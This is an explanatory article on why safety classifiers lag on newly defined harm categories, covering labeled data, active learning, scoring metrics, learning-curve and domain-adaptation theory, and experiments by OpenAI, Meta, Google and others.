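# Why safety classifiers lag on new harm categories without labeled history

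## Safety classifiers, labeled examples and how detection is scored

A safety classifier automatically scores how likely a piece of content (a post, a message, a file, a request to a chatbot) is to fall in a harm category. A harm category is a kind of content or conduct that a written policy forbids or restricts, such as threats or help with biological weapons. Social media companies, email providers, antivirus firms and AI developers all use safety classifiers because they handle far more material than their staff could read. Most classifiers learn from examples that have been labeled, usually by a person, as belonging to the category or not. A company has a labeled history, meaning a stock of labeled real examples, for a category it has policed for years, but almost no such examples for one it added last month.

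Classifiers seem likely to do worse on new harm categories, and the lack of labeled examples seems the likely reason. Both claims need checking, because a new category usually differs from an old one in several ways at once.

Software came late to this work. King and Gotimer (2020), in *How We Review Content*, recall that Facebook's review began with users reporting posts they found inappropriate and staff judging those posts one by one. Two decades after Facebook's launch, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, classifiers sort through content and settle what stays up, what comes down and what goes to a person. (The board is the outside body that reviews Meta's hardest content decisions.)

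### From a written rule to a decision

Before software can detect a threat, somebody has to write down what counts as one. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which covers the company's free moderation model, has a category for harassment that also involves violence or serious harm to a target. The comment "I will kill you" seems to fit that category. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who built an earlier version of the system, use the same sentence in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* to show the limits of such rules. They would label it as violence, but it might be perfectly acceptable in a novel.

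The classifier then outputs a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the system acts if the score exceeds a threshold. For example, Coral, a comment tool for news sites, takes its scores from Perspective API, a Google service that closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In the setup described in Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, the default threshold is 0.8. If a comment scores higher, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the second version still scores too high, a moderator accepts or rejects it.

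Scoring content is separate from acting on it. At Meta (2022), one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a different system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer. OpenAI's developer guide advises developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policies, and warns that custom policies built on those scores may need recalibration when the underlying model changes. When a classifier is said to have missed a threat, it may have given the threat a low score, or a fairly high score that was still below the threshold its owner had set.

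### Where the labels come from

A labeled history is mostly a by-product of enforcement. Users report posts, the classifier forwards those it scores with low confidence, and each decision a reviewer makes becomes a label. People re-examine some of those decisions on appeal, and a reversal can serve as a corrected label. Engineers then retrain the classifier on the larger set of labels. Meta says new enforcement technology starts with low confidence and becomes more accurate after thousands of human decisions.

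Waiting for examples to turn up is slow when the harm is rare. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. At the second rate, a person would read nearly 6,000 random prompts on average to find one example. The team therefore used active learning, which means labeling the items the classifier should learn most from. The current model scores a large random batch of real traffic. Labelers then get some items chosen at random, some that scored high for a category, and some that scored close to 0.5, where the model is least certain. After labeling, the team trains a new model and repeats the process.

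In a test with rounds of about 2,000 items each, active learning found far more hateful threats than random selection did. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the items that active learning picked, or about 13 per round, compared with 0.03% of the randomly chosen items, or less than one per round.

Active learning finds likely threats by using a model that can already recognize them a little, so a category with no labels has no useful scores to guide the search. Markov and colleagues call this the cold start problem. They partly worked around it with public datasets and with synthetic data, meaning examples written by a model or from templates; for instance, they had the language model GPT-3 write passages about self-harm. Neither source fully replaced labeled examples from real use. Models trained on public data did poorly on OpenAI's own traffic, where texts were longer and looked different,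 and large amounts of noisy synthetic text made the classifier worse once the team had plenty of good labels. Established categories therefore have a growing advantage, because a decent classifier finds more examples, which can be used to train a better one.

Newer systems may reduce this dependence on labeled examples, since a large language model can be given the policy text directly. Meta has begun moving enforcement to such models. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, one system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Solicitation is an old category, so the result is weak evidence of how such systems handle new ones. Even a classifier that needed no labels for training would still need them for testing. Meta still compares each system's decisions with those of its most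 experienced reviewers before deploying it.

### Counting hits and mistakes

Suppose a news site runs a classifier over 10,000 comments, of which 100 are threats.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless comments | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is 1%. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags (80 out of 100, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (80 out of 179, or about 45%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags (99 out of 9,900, or 1%). People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. Here the classifier flags only 1% of harmless comments, but more than half of its flags are mistakes because harmless comments outnumber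 threats 99 to 1.

F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold into a single score from 0 to 1. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) lists it among the standard measures. For the table, F1 is 0.57. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 98.8%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would get 99%.

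All of these numbers change with the threshold. If the site lowered it, the classifier might catch 95 of the 100 threats and also flag 990 harmless comments. Recall would rise to 95% and precision would fall to about 9%. Google's machine-learning course describes this trade-off as common and advises favoring recall when a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

Researchers use two other measures to evaluate a classifier's scores independently of any chosen threshold. AUC is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one; guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. AUPRC summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds. Guessing gets an AUPRC of about the base rate of the test set, so the baseline varies between test sets. Saito and Rehmsmeier put it at 0.5 when harmful and harmless items are equally common, and at 0.09 when there is one harmful item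 for every ten harmless ones. For the comments in the table, it would be 0.01.

Comparing AUPRC between categories can mislead because the score depends partly on how common each category is in the test set. OpenAI reports an AUPRC of 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment, from tests run in September 2024. The model may have learned threats badly, but some of the gap could come from threats being rarer in the test set, and OpenAI doesn't list each category's share alongside the scores.

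Recall is the most direct measure of missed harm and the hardest to get. To estimate precision, a company only has to check a sample of what it flagged. To estimate recall, it has to find the 20 threats among 9,821 comments that nobody flagged. That may be why platforms publish measures other than recall, such as the proactive rate (of the content a platform acted on, the share it found before a user reported it). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave enforcement precision for the first time, at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Those figures don't measure how many violating posts stayed up.

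Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that when a harm has too few samples for a reliable precision estimate, Meta uses the precision figure from the next broader grouping to calculate the number of wrongful removals for that harm. A new category has few removals to sample, so it is the most likely to get a figure from a broader grouping, and the resulting count may not reveal much about the category itself.

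Errors in the labels also affect every measure calculated from them. On Instagram, the estimated share of views that went to adult nudity and sexual activity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which altered how people labeled the samples.

### Missed harm and blocked harmless requests

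A classifier that lags on a new category can miss harmful items, which lowers its recall. Most people think of lag this way, but it can also appear as low precision and a high false positive rate. This can happen when a developer who knows the classifier is immature sets it broadly to avoid misses, so that it also blocks a lot of harmless material. Recall may then look excellent from the first day.

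Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives. Requests the classifier flagged went to a less capable model. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and the alternative to broad blocking was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

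The users blocked by mistake included Rob Patro, who maintains salmon, a widely used program for analyzing RNA sequencing data. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable on its release day to help translate salmon from one programming language to another. The system immediately rejected the request on safety grounds and offered an older model. The request touched on genomics, but rewriting an existing program's code has very little to do with weapons work.

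By August 7 Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, adding detailed exceptions for benign uses, and had retrained it on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model dropped by about 85%. Anthropic says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use work can serve both legitimate and harmful ends). It gives no recall figure for either version, so it is unclear whether the narrower classifier misses more. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

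The improvement came from clearer rules and new training data together, and the original breadth was partly a deliberate response to the stakes. The episode therefore does not show which of these mattered most, or how much of this was due to a shortage of labels.

### Four explanations that overlap

The poor results on new categories have four possible explanations: the categories are recent, they have few labeled examples, they are hard to define clearly, or they differ from the harms that the classifier has already learned.

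Of the four candidates, age seems the weakest, because a classifier learns nothing from the passage of time itself. Age presumably has its effect through the other three. An older category can even be harder to detect. Fraud is an old category, but scammers keep changing their methods, so last year's labels may describe scams that nobody runs anymore.

Labeling more examples is a simple, if expensive, remedy for a shortage of labels, but it works less well when the problem is how the harm is defined. Bullying has been around for as long as social media, yet Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) still gives it as a case where the technology's assessment may be uncertain, because so much depends on the relationship between the people involved. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions leave labelers to rely on their own judgment, which produces inconsistent labels that are hard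 for the model to learn from.

A classifier can work better on a category with no labeled history if the category resembles ones it already covers. A classifier trained to detect hateful language and violent language, for example, is better placed to detect hateful threats. The extreme case is a near-copy, which Meta says its technology can catch millions of times. But resemblance can also mislead a classifier. Meta gives the example of a false health headline that becomes accurate after two small word changes, so that an image almost identical to a forbidden one is harmless.

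OpenAI's early results show how hard it is to separate these explanations. Markov and colleagues trained a classifier on about 90,000 public examples and tested it on real traffic. It reached an AUPRC of 0.063 for self-harm, against 0.698 for sexual content. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the self-harm score to only 0.086, while adding 60,000 labeled examples from OpenAI's own traffic raised it to 0.621. Self-harm is not a new harm, so novelty cannot explain its low initial score. The larger gain could come from the additional labels, from their similarity to the test data, or from both, because the labeled examples and the test data came from the same traffic.

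The score for harassment rose from 0.258 to 0.453 over the same three stages. It finished well below the score for self-harm, even though harassment was about six times as common in randomly sampled traffic. An unclear definition of harassment would explain the gap, and OpenAI was still reworking the category at the time. But this is a guess, because nobody in that experiment varied the definition while holding the labels fixed.

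In ordinary company data the four nearly always occur together. A category that has existed for ten years has accumulated ten years of reports and appeals. Its owners have rewritten the rules each time reviewers disagreed, and its examples have shaped what later classifiers treat as familiar. A new category starts with none of this. Comparing old categories with new ones will therefore show a gap under any of the four explanations. The informative cases are the exceptions, such as an old harm that nobody labeled or a new one with an unusually clear rule.

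## What statistics predicts when examples are few

Company records mix the four explanations together, but in a formula one quantity can change while the others stay fixed. Two results from statistical theory apply directly to new harm categories. The learning curve relates a classifier's error to the number of examples it trained on, and a theorem covers classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another. Simple arithmetic about rare events matters at least as much, partly because it applies to the tests as well as the classifiers.

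### Learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured learning curves for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained models on slices of a large dataset, each slice about twice the size of the one before, and scored all the models on the same held-out examples. Error fell roughly along this curve:

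error ≈ α × m^β + γ

Here m is the number of training examples and α sets the height of the curve. The exponent β is negative and sets how quickly error falls. The constant γ is the floor that error approaches.

For a new harm category, the number of labeled examples, m, starts near zero and grows as reviewers make decisions. A better model can lower α, but Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures moved the error curve down without making it steeper. Theory doesn't give the steepness, β, for a given problem, so a company can't know it for a new category until it has enough labels to train on datasets of several sizes. The error floor, γ, comes from wrong labels and from cases where the available information isn't enough to determine the right label. A vague policy probably raises γ because it leads to inconsistent labels.

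Earlier theory predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, halving the error above the floor takes four times as many examples. Hestness and colleagues usually measured exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. Halving that error takes about seven times as many examples at −0.35 and about 20,000 times as many at −0.07.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that α is 1, β is −0.3 and a clearly defined harm category has an error floor of 5%. The error is about 30% with 100 labels, 11% with 10,000 and just under 7% with a million. A new category would lag badly at first and then catch up most of the way, because the early labels reduce error the most. If an older category had a vague definition and a floor of 20%, its error would be about 22% even with a million labels, while a new, clearly defined category would reach 18% with a thousand.

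The curve is flat at first, while a model has too few examples to do better than guess. In the image experiments, which had 1,000 kinds of object, this lasted until the models had roughly 25 pictures of each kind. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) describes poorly trained text classifiers that always chose the majority class, which for a harm classifier would mean letting everything through.

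Real curves are also less regular than the formula. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) reports that about 14% of the learning curves in its database, which covers 265 datasets, were clearly irregular. Error sometimes rose for a while as data was added, or dropped suddenly after a long flat stretch. The share of irregular curves ranged from 1.5% for decision trees to 58% for one type of support vector machine. The datasets were tables, mostly small, so the 14% may not apply to text or images. Still, a company that has tried 200 labels and then 400 should be wary of using those two results to predict the effect of adding more.

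### Borrowing from older categories

The learning curve assumes that the training examples and the later traffic are of the same kind. A company with no labels for a new category has to train on the harms it knows and hope that the result carries over. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly this can go. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from current users' email and now has to serve a new user, who gets different mail. For any rule h that the classifier might learn:

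ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ

The terms ε_old(h) and ε_new(h) are the rule's error rates on the old and new data, and d is the distance between the two. To get λ, take the single rule that does best on old and new data together, and add up its two error rates. (The full theorem has one more term, for the error in estimating d from a limited sample.)

Any two rules that the classifier could have learned disagree on some fraction of the old data and some fraction of the new. The distance d is twice the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair of rules. This matters because labels cannot be used to choose between rules that agree on every labeled example. For example, one rule might flag posts that contain the word "kill", and another might flag posts that threaten a person. If the word appears in every old threat and nowhere else in the old data, both rules fit the labels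 perfectly, but they disagree when somebody makes a threat in other words.

Suppose an online marketplace has a classifier for fake shops and wants to use it on fake charity appeals. The company can measure ε_old, the classifier's error on fake shops, from its existing labels. The distance is large if the appeals use different words and pictures from the shops. The size of λ depends on whether any single rule could handle both. The rule "asks strangers for money under a false identity" might work if the classifier has some evidence about identity. If it has only the text, and fake appeals read just like real ones, every rule will do poorly on appeals and λ will be high. A company also raises λ when it forbids something its old policy allowed, because the old labels mark as harmless what the new policy counts as harmful.

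A company can estimate the distance without any labels by training a second classifier to tell old items from new ones. The more easily that classifier succeeds, the further apart the two sets are. Estimating λ, however, requires labels from the new data, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labels to measure it accurately would not need to adapt an old classifier. So the theorem is least reassuring for a company that has no labels for the new harm.

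The same researchers tried their ideas on Amazon reviews, training a classifier to separate praise from complaints about one type of product and testing it on clothing. Error was higher when the training reviews were for products more distant from clothing. They could treat λ as negligible because words of praise mean much the same for a book as for a shirt, but it may not be negligible across harm categories.

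The theorem gives an upper limit on error, so a large distance allows for failure but doesn't predict it. For book and DVD reviews, the estimated distance alone pushed that limit well above 50%, the error rate of a coin toss. The theorem also concerns overall error, which a rare harm barely changes. If a new kind of threat makes up 0.03% of traffic, a classifier can miss all of it and add only 0.03 percentage points to its overall error. The measured distance between last month's traffic and this month's would also be tiny. To learn anything useful about the new threat from the limit, a company would have to apply it to a set containing many such threats, which somebody would first have to find.

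Old examples become less useful as labeled examples of the new category accumulate. Ben-David and colleagues worked out when a learner should drop the old data entirely. In their worked case, chosen to resemble the review experiments, the threshold was about 3,130 labeled new examples. Beyond that, even an unlimited supply of old examples would do more harm than good. The threshold grows with the inverse square of the distance (including λ), so halving the distance quadruples it. Old examples therefore stay useful for much longer when the new category closely resembles an old one. Markov and colleagues similarly warned that public academic data could hurt once they had enough properly labeled examples of their own.

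### What a rare harm costs to label

Both results take the number of examples as given and leave out the work of finding them. OpenAI found hateful threats in 0.03% of random items and 0.67% of items picked by active learning. At those rates, labelers would have to read about 333,000 random items to collect 100 threats, or about 15,000 items picked by active learning. At 30 seconds an item, the random search would take nearly 2,800 hours and the active learning search 125. At the 0.017% rate that OpenAI reported for another sample, labelers would have to read about 588,000 random items.

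These costs compound with the learning curve. At an exponent of −0.3, halving the error above the floor takes ten times as many labels, so the next step after 333,000 random items is more than three million. Even the 25 examples per class at which the image models stopped guessing would take about 83,000 random items for a harm this rare. (Text classifiers rarely start from nothing, so 25 is only a rough guide.)

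Because of the cold start problem, a company with a truly new harm category may not be able to use fewer items at first. OpenAI's test began with a model trained on 6,000 labeled public examples. If the starting model cannot recognize the new harm at all, the number of items needed will start closer to 333,000.

A harm category can be rare without being new, though. Self-harm, an old concern, made up only 0.09% of the random items, while sexual content made up 1.49%, a rate that would yield 100 examples from about 6,700 items. A new scam that spreads quickly could be far more common than self-harm, so finding enough examples would require labeling fewer items. Part of the lag that appears to come from a category's newness may therefore come from its rarity, which can affect old categories just as much.

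### Why most flags on a rare harm are wrong

With a base rate of 1%, more than half of the news site's flags were mistakes. For a rarer harm, the share of mistaken flags is much higher. If 0.03% of a million items are threats, a classifier with 90% recall catches 270 of the 300 threats. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,997 of the 999,700 harmless items. Only 270 of its 10,267 flags are right, or about 2.6%, so reviewers would see about 37 false alarms for every real threat flagged.

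In general, if π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

At a base rate of 1.49%, the same recall and false positive rate give a precision of about 58%. The classifier separates harmful from harmless content equally well in both categories, but comparing them by precision alone would suggest that it had learned one far better.

For half its flags on the rare category to be correct, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.027%, or 37 times lower. Raising the threshold could achieve this, but the classifier would miss more threats. It could also learn to better distinguish threats from harmless posts, but that requires labeled examples of harmless posts that resemble threats, such as song lyrics and jokes between friends. A new category has few of these too, because labelers mostly find them by reviewing the classifier's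 false alarms.

A new harm's base rate can also change quickly. If these threats became ten times as common, the same classifier's precision would rise from 2.6% to about 21%. A company that saw precision climb in the months after launch might credit the new labels when the real cause was the spread of the harm.

### The rule of three

Suppose a company runs its classifier on 50 real examples of a new harm, and it catches every one. The measured recall is 100%, but the true recall could be lower. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. A classifier that misses 1% of such content would therefore catch all 50 examples about 60% of the time.

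If a test of n cases finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 50 cases the limit is 6%. This is called the rule of three, and it comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of seeing no failures when the failure rate is p, equal to 0.05 and solving for p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications, and gave it for series of more than 30 patients.

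Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests in which people try to get harmful answers out of an AI model. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that gave a harmful answer once in every 1,000 prompts would pass such a test cleanly 59% of the time. Clean results can still be informative about more common harms. For a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, 299 clean trials are enough to bring the chance of a misleading pass below 5%.

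The same 299 cases would let a company claim, at 95% confidence, that its classifier misses less than 1% of a new harm, provided it catches all of them. But every case has to be harmful, and at a base rate of 0.03%, finding 299 by random sampling would mean labeling about a million items, three times as many as for the 100 training examples.

A small test is just as imprecise when its results include some misses. If a classifier catches 18 of 20 harmful items, its measured recall is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. That result would be consistent with both an established category with 95% recall and a new one with 75%.

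Active learning could supply 299 threats from about 45,000 labels, but it partly selects items that the current model already scores highly. A test built from them would tend to overstate recall because it would omit many of the threats that the model scores low. Synthetic examples avoid the search, but they tend to come in families of near-identical variants, and a classifier that catches one variant will probably catch the others. Kaur gives the usual correction, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the size of each family and ρ is how strongly results within a family are correlated. With families of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, 300 synthetic cases count as about 88 independent ones, and the limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

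A larger problem is that synthetic cases may not resemble the real harm. Kaur notes that a clean result on one set of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for another, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Such a reason is hard to give when nobody has seen many real examples. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) describes versions of the rule that use earlier knowledge, and a company could use one to get a tighter limit for a category that seems similar to an old one. That limit would depend on the assumed similarity, which is often what the company hoped to test.

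The rule can also make a new category look worse than it is. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule may suggest a higher frequency for an unobserved side effect than the true one. The same happens if a classifier catches all 3,000 test cases of an old harm and all 30 of a new one. The upper limit on its miss rate is 0.1% for the old harm and 10% for the new one, but the difference comes entirely from the size of the tests.

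### Where age comes in

None of these formulas includes a category's age, which fits the idea that age matters only through other factors, such as extra labels, which raise m, and clearer rules, which lower the floor. Drift has the opposite effect, because as people change how they behave, stored labels resemble current traffic less and the distance d grows. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes keeping Google's ad policy classifiers up to date as a significant challenge because new threats constantly emerge.

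If the theory is right, a classifier should do about equally well on two categories with the same number of labels, equally clear rules and the same similarity to current traffic, even if one is ten years old and the other ten days old. The theory doesn't predict which of these effects will be largest in practice, because α, β, d and λ have to be measured.

### What the curve leaves out

Hestness and colleagues trained their models from scratch. Most current text classifiers start from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, and the simple learning curve doesn't account for what that model has learned. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) found in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* that this pretraining effectively multiplies the size of the dataset used for later training. A hundred labels might then be as useful as several hundred or several thousand, depending on how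 general the model is and how close the new task is to the text it was trained on.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted an extended curve to a language model with 2.8 billion parameters:

loss = (pretraining term + transfer gap) × fine-tuning term + floor

The pretraining term shrinks as the model reads more general text, and the fine-tuning term shrinks as it gets more examples of the task. The transfer gap is what would remain of the bracket after unlimited pretraining. Barnett estimated the gap at 0.17 for mathematics papers and 2.57 for an encyclopedia about an invented universe. By analogy, a model might need few labels for a new harm that people have long discussed in print and many for one that depends on unfamiliar slang or conduct. This is only an analogy, because Barnett measured text prediction and did not test the model as a classifier.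 The gap for the genome of a house cat was surprisingly small, at 0.55, which Barnett attributes to the genome having little structure for the model to learn.

Pretraining may help less when a concept is missing from the training data. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tested this on models trained without the number zero. The models struggled on problems involving zero when given no examples but improved quickly with a few. Language pretraining reduced the number of examples needed by 48.5% on average but did not eliminate the need for them.

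A model can also work from a written definition. In *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used descriptions of forbidden images in place of extensive labeled data. One way to measure the value of a written definition is to count the labels a trained classifier needs before it beats a general model that has had none. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) found that 30 to 40 labels were enough on four tasks with several classes. Of the four yes-or-no tasks, which are closer to deciding whether a post breaks a rule, three needed about 350 labels and one needed 4,250. None of the eight tasks was about harmful content. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, by Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), did include hate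 speech, where a trained classifier overtook Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options it is given, after 100 to 250 labels. On one task of sorting user requests, the classifier never clearly overtook Jev, even with the full training set.

For hate speech, the general model's head start was worth a few hundred labels at most. A great deal has been written about hate speech, so the figure could be quite different for a harm that nobody has described yet. But a head start of that size could still save a lot of work. At a base rate of 0.03%, a company would have to review more than 800,000 random items to find 250 threats.

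## Experiments that vary the amount of labeled data

Few experiments change only the labels, because new labels tend to come from a different source than the old ones. Several come close enough to separate the effect of the number of labels from the effect of their kind.

### Three training sets at OpenAI

The clearest early example comes from OpenAI, where Markov and colleagues trained versions of a classifier on 90,000 public examples, on those plus 69,000 synthetic ones, and on all of these plus 60,000 labeled items from OpenAI's own traffic. They tested each version on about 5,500 items from that traffic. The classifier scored five broad categories and three severe subcategories (sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence). The last three columns of the table below give the average AUPRC over three training runs.

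| Category | Share of random traffic | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus OpenAI traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
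| Self-harm | 0.09% | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |

Across the eight categories, the rank correlation between how common a category was and its final score is exactly zero. Hateful threats were the rarest category but finished at 0.851, while harassment, which was 18 times as common, finished at 0.453. Self-harm, which was also rare, did badly until people labeled real examples of it and then mostly caught up, but hateful threats don't fit that pattern.

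That comparison has weaknesses. A harm's share of traffic is a stand-in for its number of labels, which the main text of the paper doesn't give. The AUPRC baselines also differ between categories. A random sample of 5,500 items would contain about two hateful threats, so either OpenAI enriched the test set or the 0.851 is based on very few positive examples. Comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons down a column, because OpenAI tested every version of the classifier on the same items.

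Hateful threats resemble other hate speech, and academic researchers have published many examples of it. This may explain the score for hateful threats, if that score is reliable.

Performance also seems to depend on how closely the test labels match the classifier's own category definitions. On public text labeled under OpenAI's rules, the finished classifier beat Perspective API in all four categories that both covered. On comments from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, it scored 0.614 on threats to Perspective's 0.749, even though it had trained on half of that dataset's training examples. The two companies' categories matched only approximately.

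The last column of the table combines the effect of more labels with that of more familiar text, and another part of the experiment helps to separate them. Markov and colleagues gave the classifier 100,000 unlabeled items from OpenAI's traffic and trained it to represent them in the same way as public text, so that differences in style and length would matter less. (The technique is a form of domain adversarial training.)

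With only public labels, this technique raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 and the graphic violence score from 0.165 to 0.453. The graphic violence score was slightly higher than the ordinary classifier's with all 60,000 labeled items, so a good part of the initial deficit came from unfamiliar text. But self-harm still needed the labeled traffic to get above 0.6. For hate, which by then had plenty of suitable labels, the technique slightly lowered the final score, from 0.843 to 0.818.

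### Harmful labels and total labels

OpenAI's active-learning experiment is a cleaner test in one respect, because the two classifiers it compared received the same number of labels from the same source. Both started with the same public examples. In each of three rounds, one got randomly chosen items and the other got items that active learning had picked from a pool of 500,000.

About 40% of the actively chosen items broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Active selection found from 10 times as many harmful items, for sexual content involving minors, to 22 times as many, for hateful threats. At those rates, three rounds of about 2,000 items would produce 111 self-harm items instead of five. The actively trained classifier improved more in every category, and Markov and colleagues put the gain at up to tenfold for rare categories. The total number of labels can't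 explain the difference, because it was the same for both classifiers.

Part of OpenAI's method, having people label the items a classifier is least sure about, is decades old. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, found that it sharply reduced the labeling needed. OpenAI combined these borderline items with likely violations, so its experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

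In *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor*, Bates and Gurevych (2024) trained several classifiers on between 100 and 1,000 labeled texts, of which 2%, 10%, 25% or 50% were harmful. The table shows results for RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, on a set of toxic comments. The scores are average precision, a metric closely related to AUPRC, with the number of harmful examples in brackets.

| Harmful share | 100 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
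|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.079 (2) | 0.212 (10) | 0.338 (20) |
| 10% | 0.241 (10) | 0.431 (50) | 0.521 (100) |
| 25% | 0.342 (25) | 0.455 (125) | 0.524 (250) |
| 50% | 0.323 (50) | 0.427 (250) | 0.541 (500) |

With 100 labels, the score more than quadrupled when the number of harmful examples rose from two to 25. A thousand labels that included only 20 harmful examples produced about the same score as 100 labels that included 50. If a company reports having 1,000 labels for a new category, readers therefore can't tell much about how well its classifier is likely to work unless it also reports how many are harmful.

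Harmless examples are useful as well. With 50 harmful examples, the score was 0.323 when the set had 50 harmless ones and 0.431 when it had 450. And once the classifier had 100 harmful examples among 1,000 labels, replacing hundreds of harmless examples with harmful ones barely helped. (Each figure averages five random draws, which often differed by several points, so the small differences in the table mean little.)

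More labels didn't help every method. One classifier that retrained its whole text encoder at each step scored 0.357 with 100 balanced labels and 0.374 with 1,000. All the methods performed worst on a set of political statements labeled true or false. Bates and Gurevych think the statements probably lack the context needed to judge them, in which case extra labels can't bring the error rate below a high minimum.

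The quality of labels can matter more than either count. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025), a blogger's summary of a Google Research post, reports that Google replaced about 100,000 crowd-sourced labels with 250 to 450 expert ones, choosing the items over five or six rounds of active learning. The resulting model agreed with experts 55–65% more. This is good evidence that a few hundred labels can be effective, but Google switched from crowd workers to experts and from random items to borderline ones at the same time, so it is weak evidence about which change caused the improvement.

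### Examples and labels made by machines

OpenAI had mixed results with synthetic data, which seems an obvious remedy for a category with no labeled history. Its 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score for hate from 0.417 to 0.551 but lowered the score for graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093.

How the team made the examples may explain some of this. Earlier versions of the classifier had treated the bare phrase "black women" as hateful. Markov and colleagues wrote templates that called a subject selfish or foolish, then filled in either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket. To classify both kinds correctly, the classifier had to learn that neither an insulting word nor the name of a group is hateful by itself. Examples like these would do little to improve detection of self-harm, where the score rose by only 0.023. But they don't explain why detection of sexual content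 involving minors improved so much.

Markov and colleagues added noisy synthetic text amounting to twice their existing labeled data, and the classifier got worse. They had labeled each passage according to its prompt, so a passage counted as harmful if the prompt had asked for something harmful. Other researchers had reported gains from similar data, but many of them had started with only a handful of labels, which Markov and colleagues suspect explains the difference.

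*SafetyPairs* (2025) fits that explanation. Its method edits an unsafe image just enough to make it safe, which gives a classifier two nearly identical images with opposite labels. These pairs serve roughly the same purpose for images as the black blanket did for text. Small classifiers trained on few examples had higher F1 and AUC with the pairs than with unpaired images.

Machine labels can also work at very large scale if people check the first stage of the labeling. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that looks for ads that become offensive next to a particular search, such as an adult-themed mask shown for "halloween costumes". Google's previous classifier was trained only on human labels, which were noisy and included very few offensive pairs. Repeating the rare examples during training hardly helped, and deeper models often became more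 confident in their mistakes.

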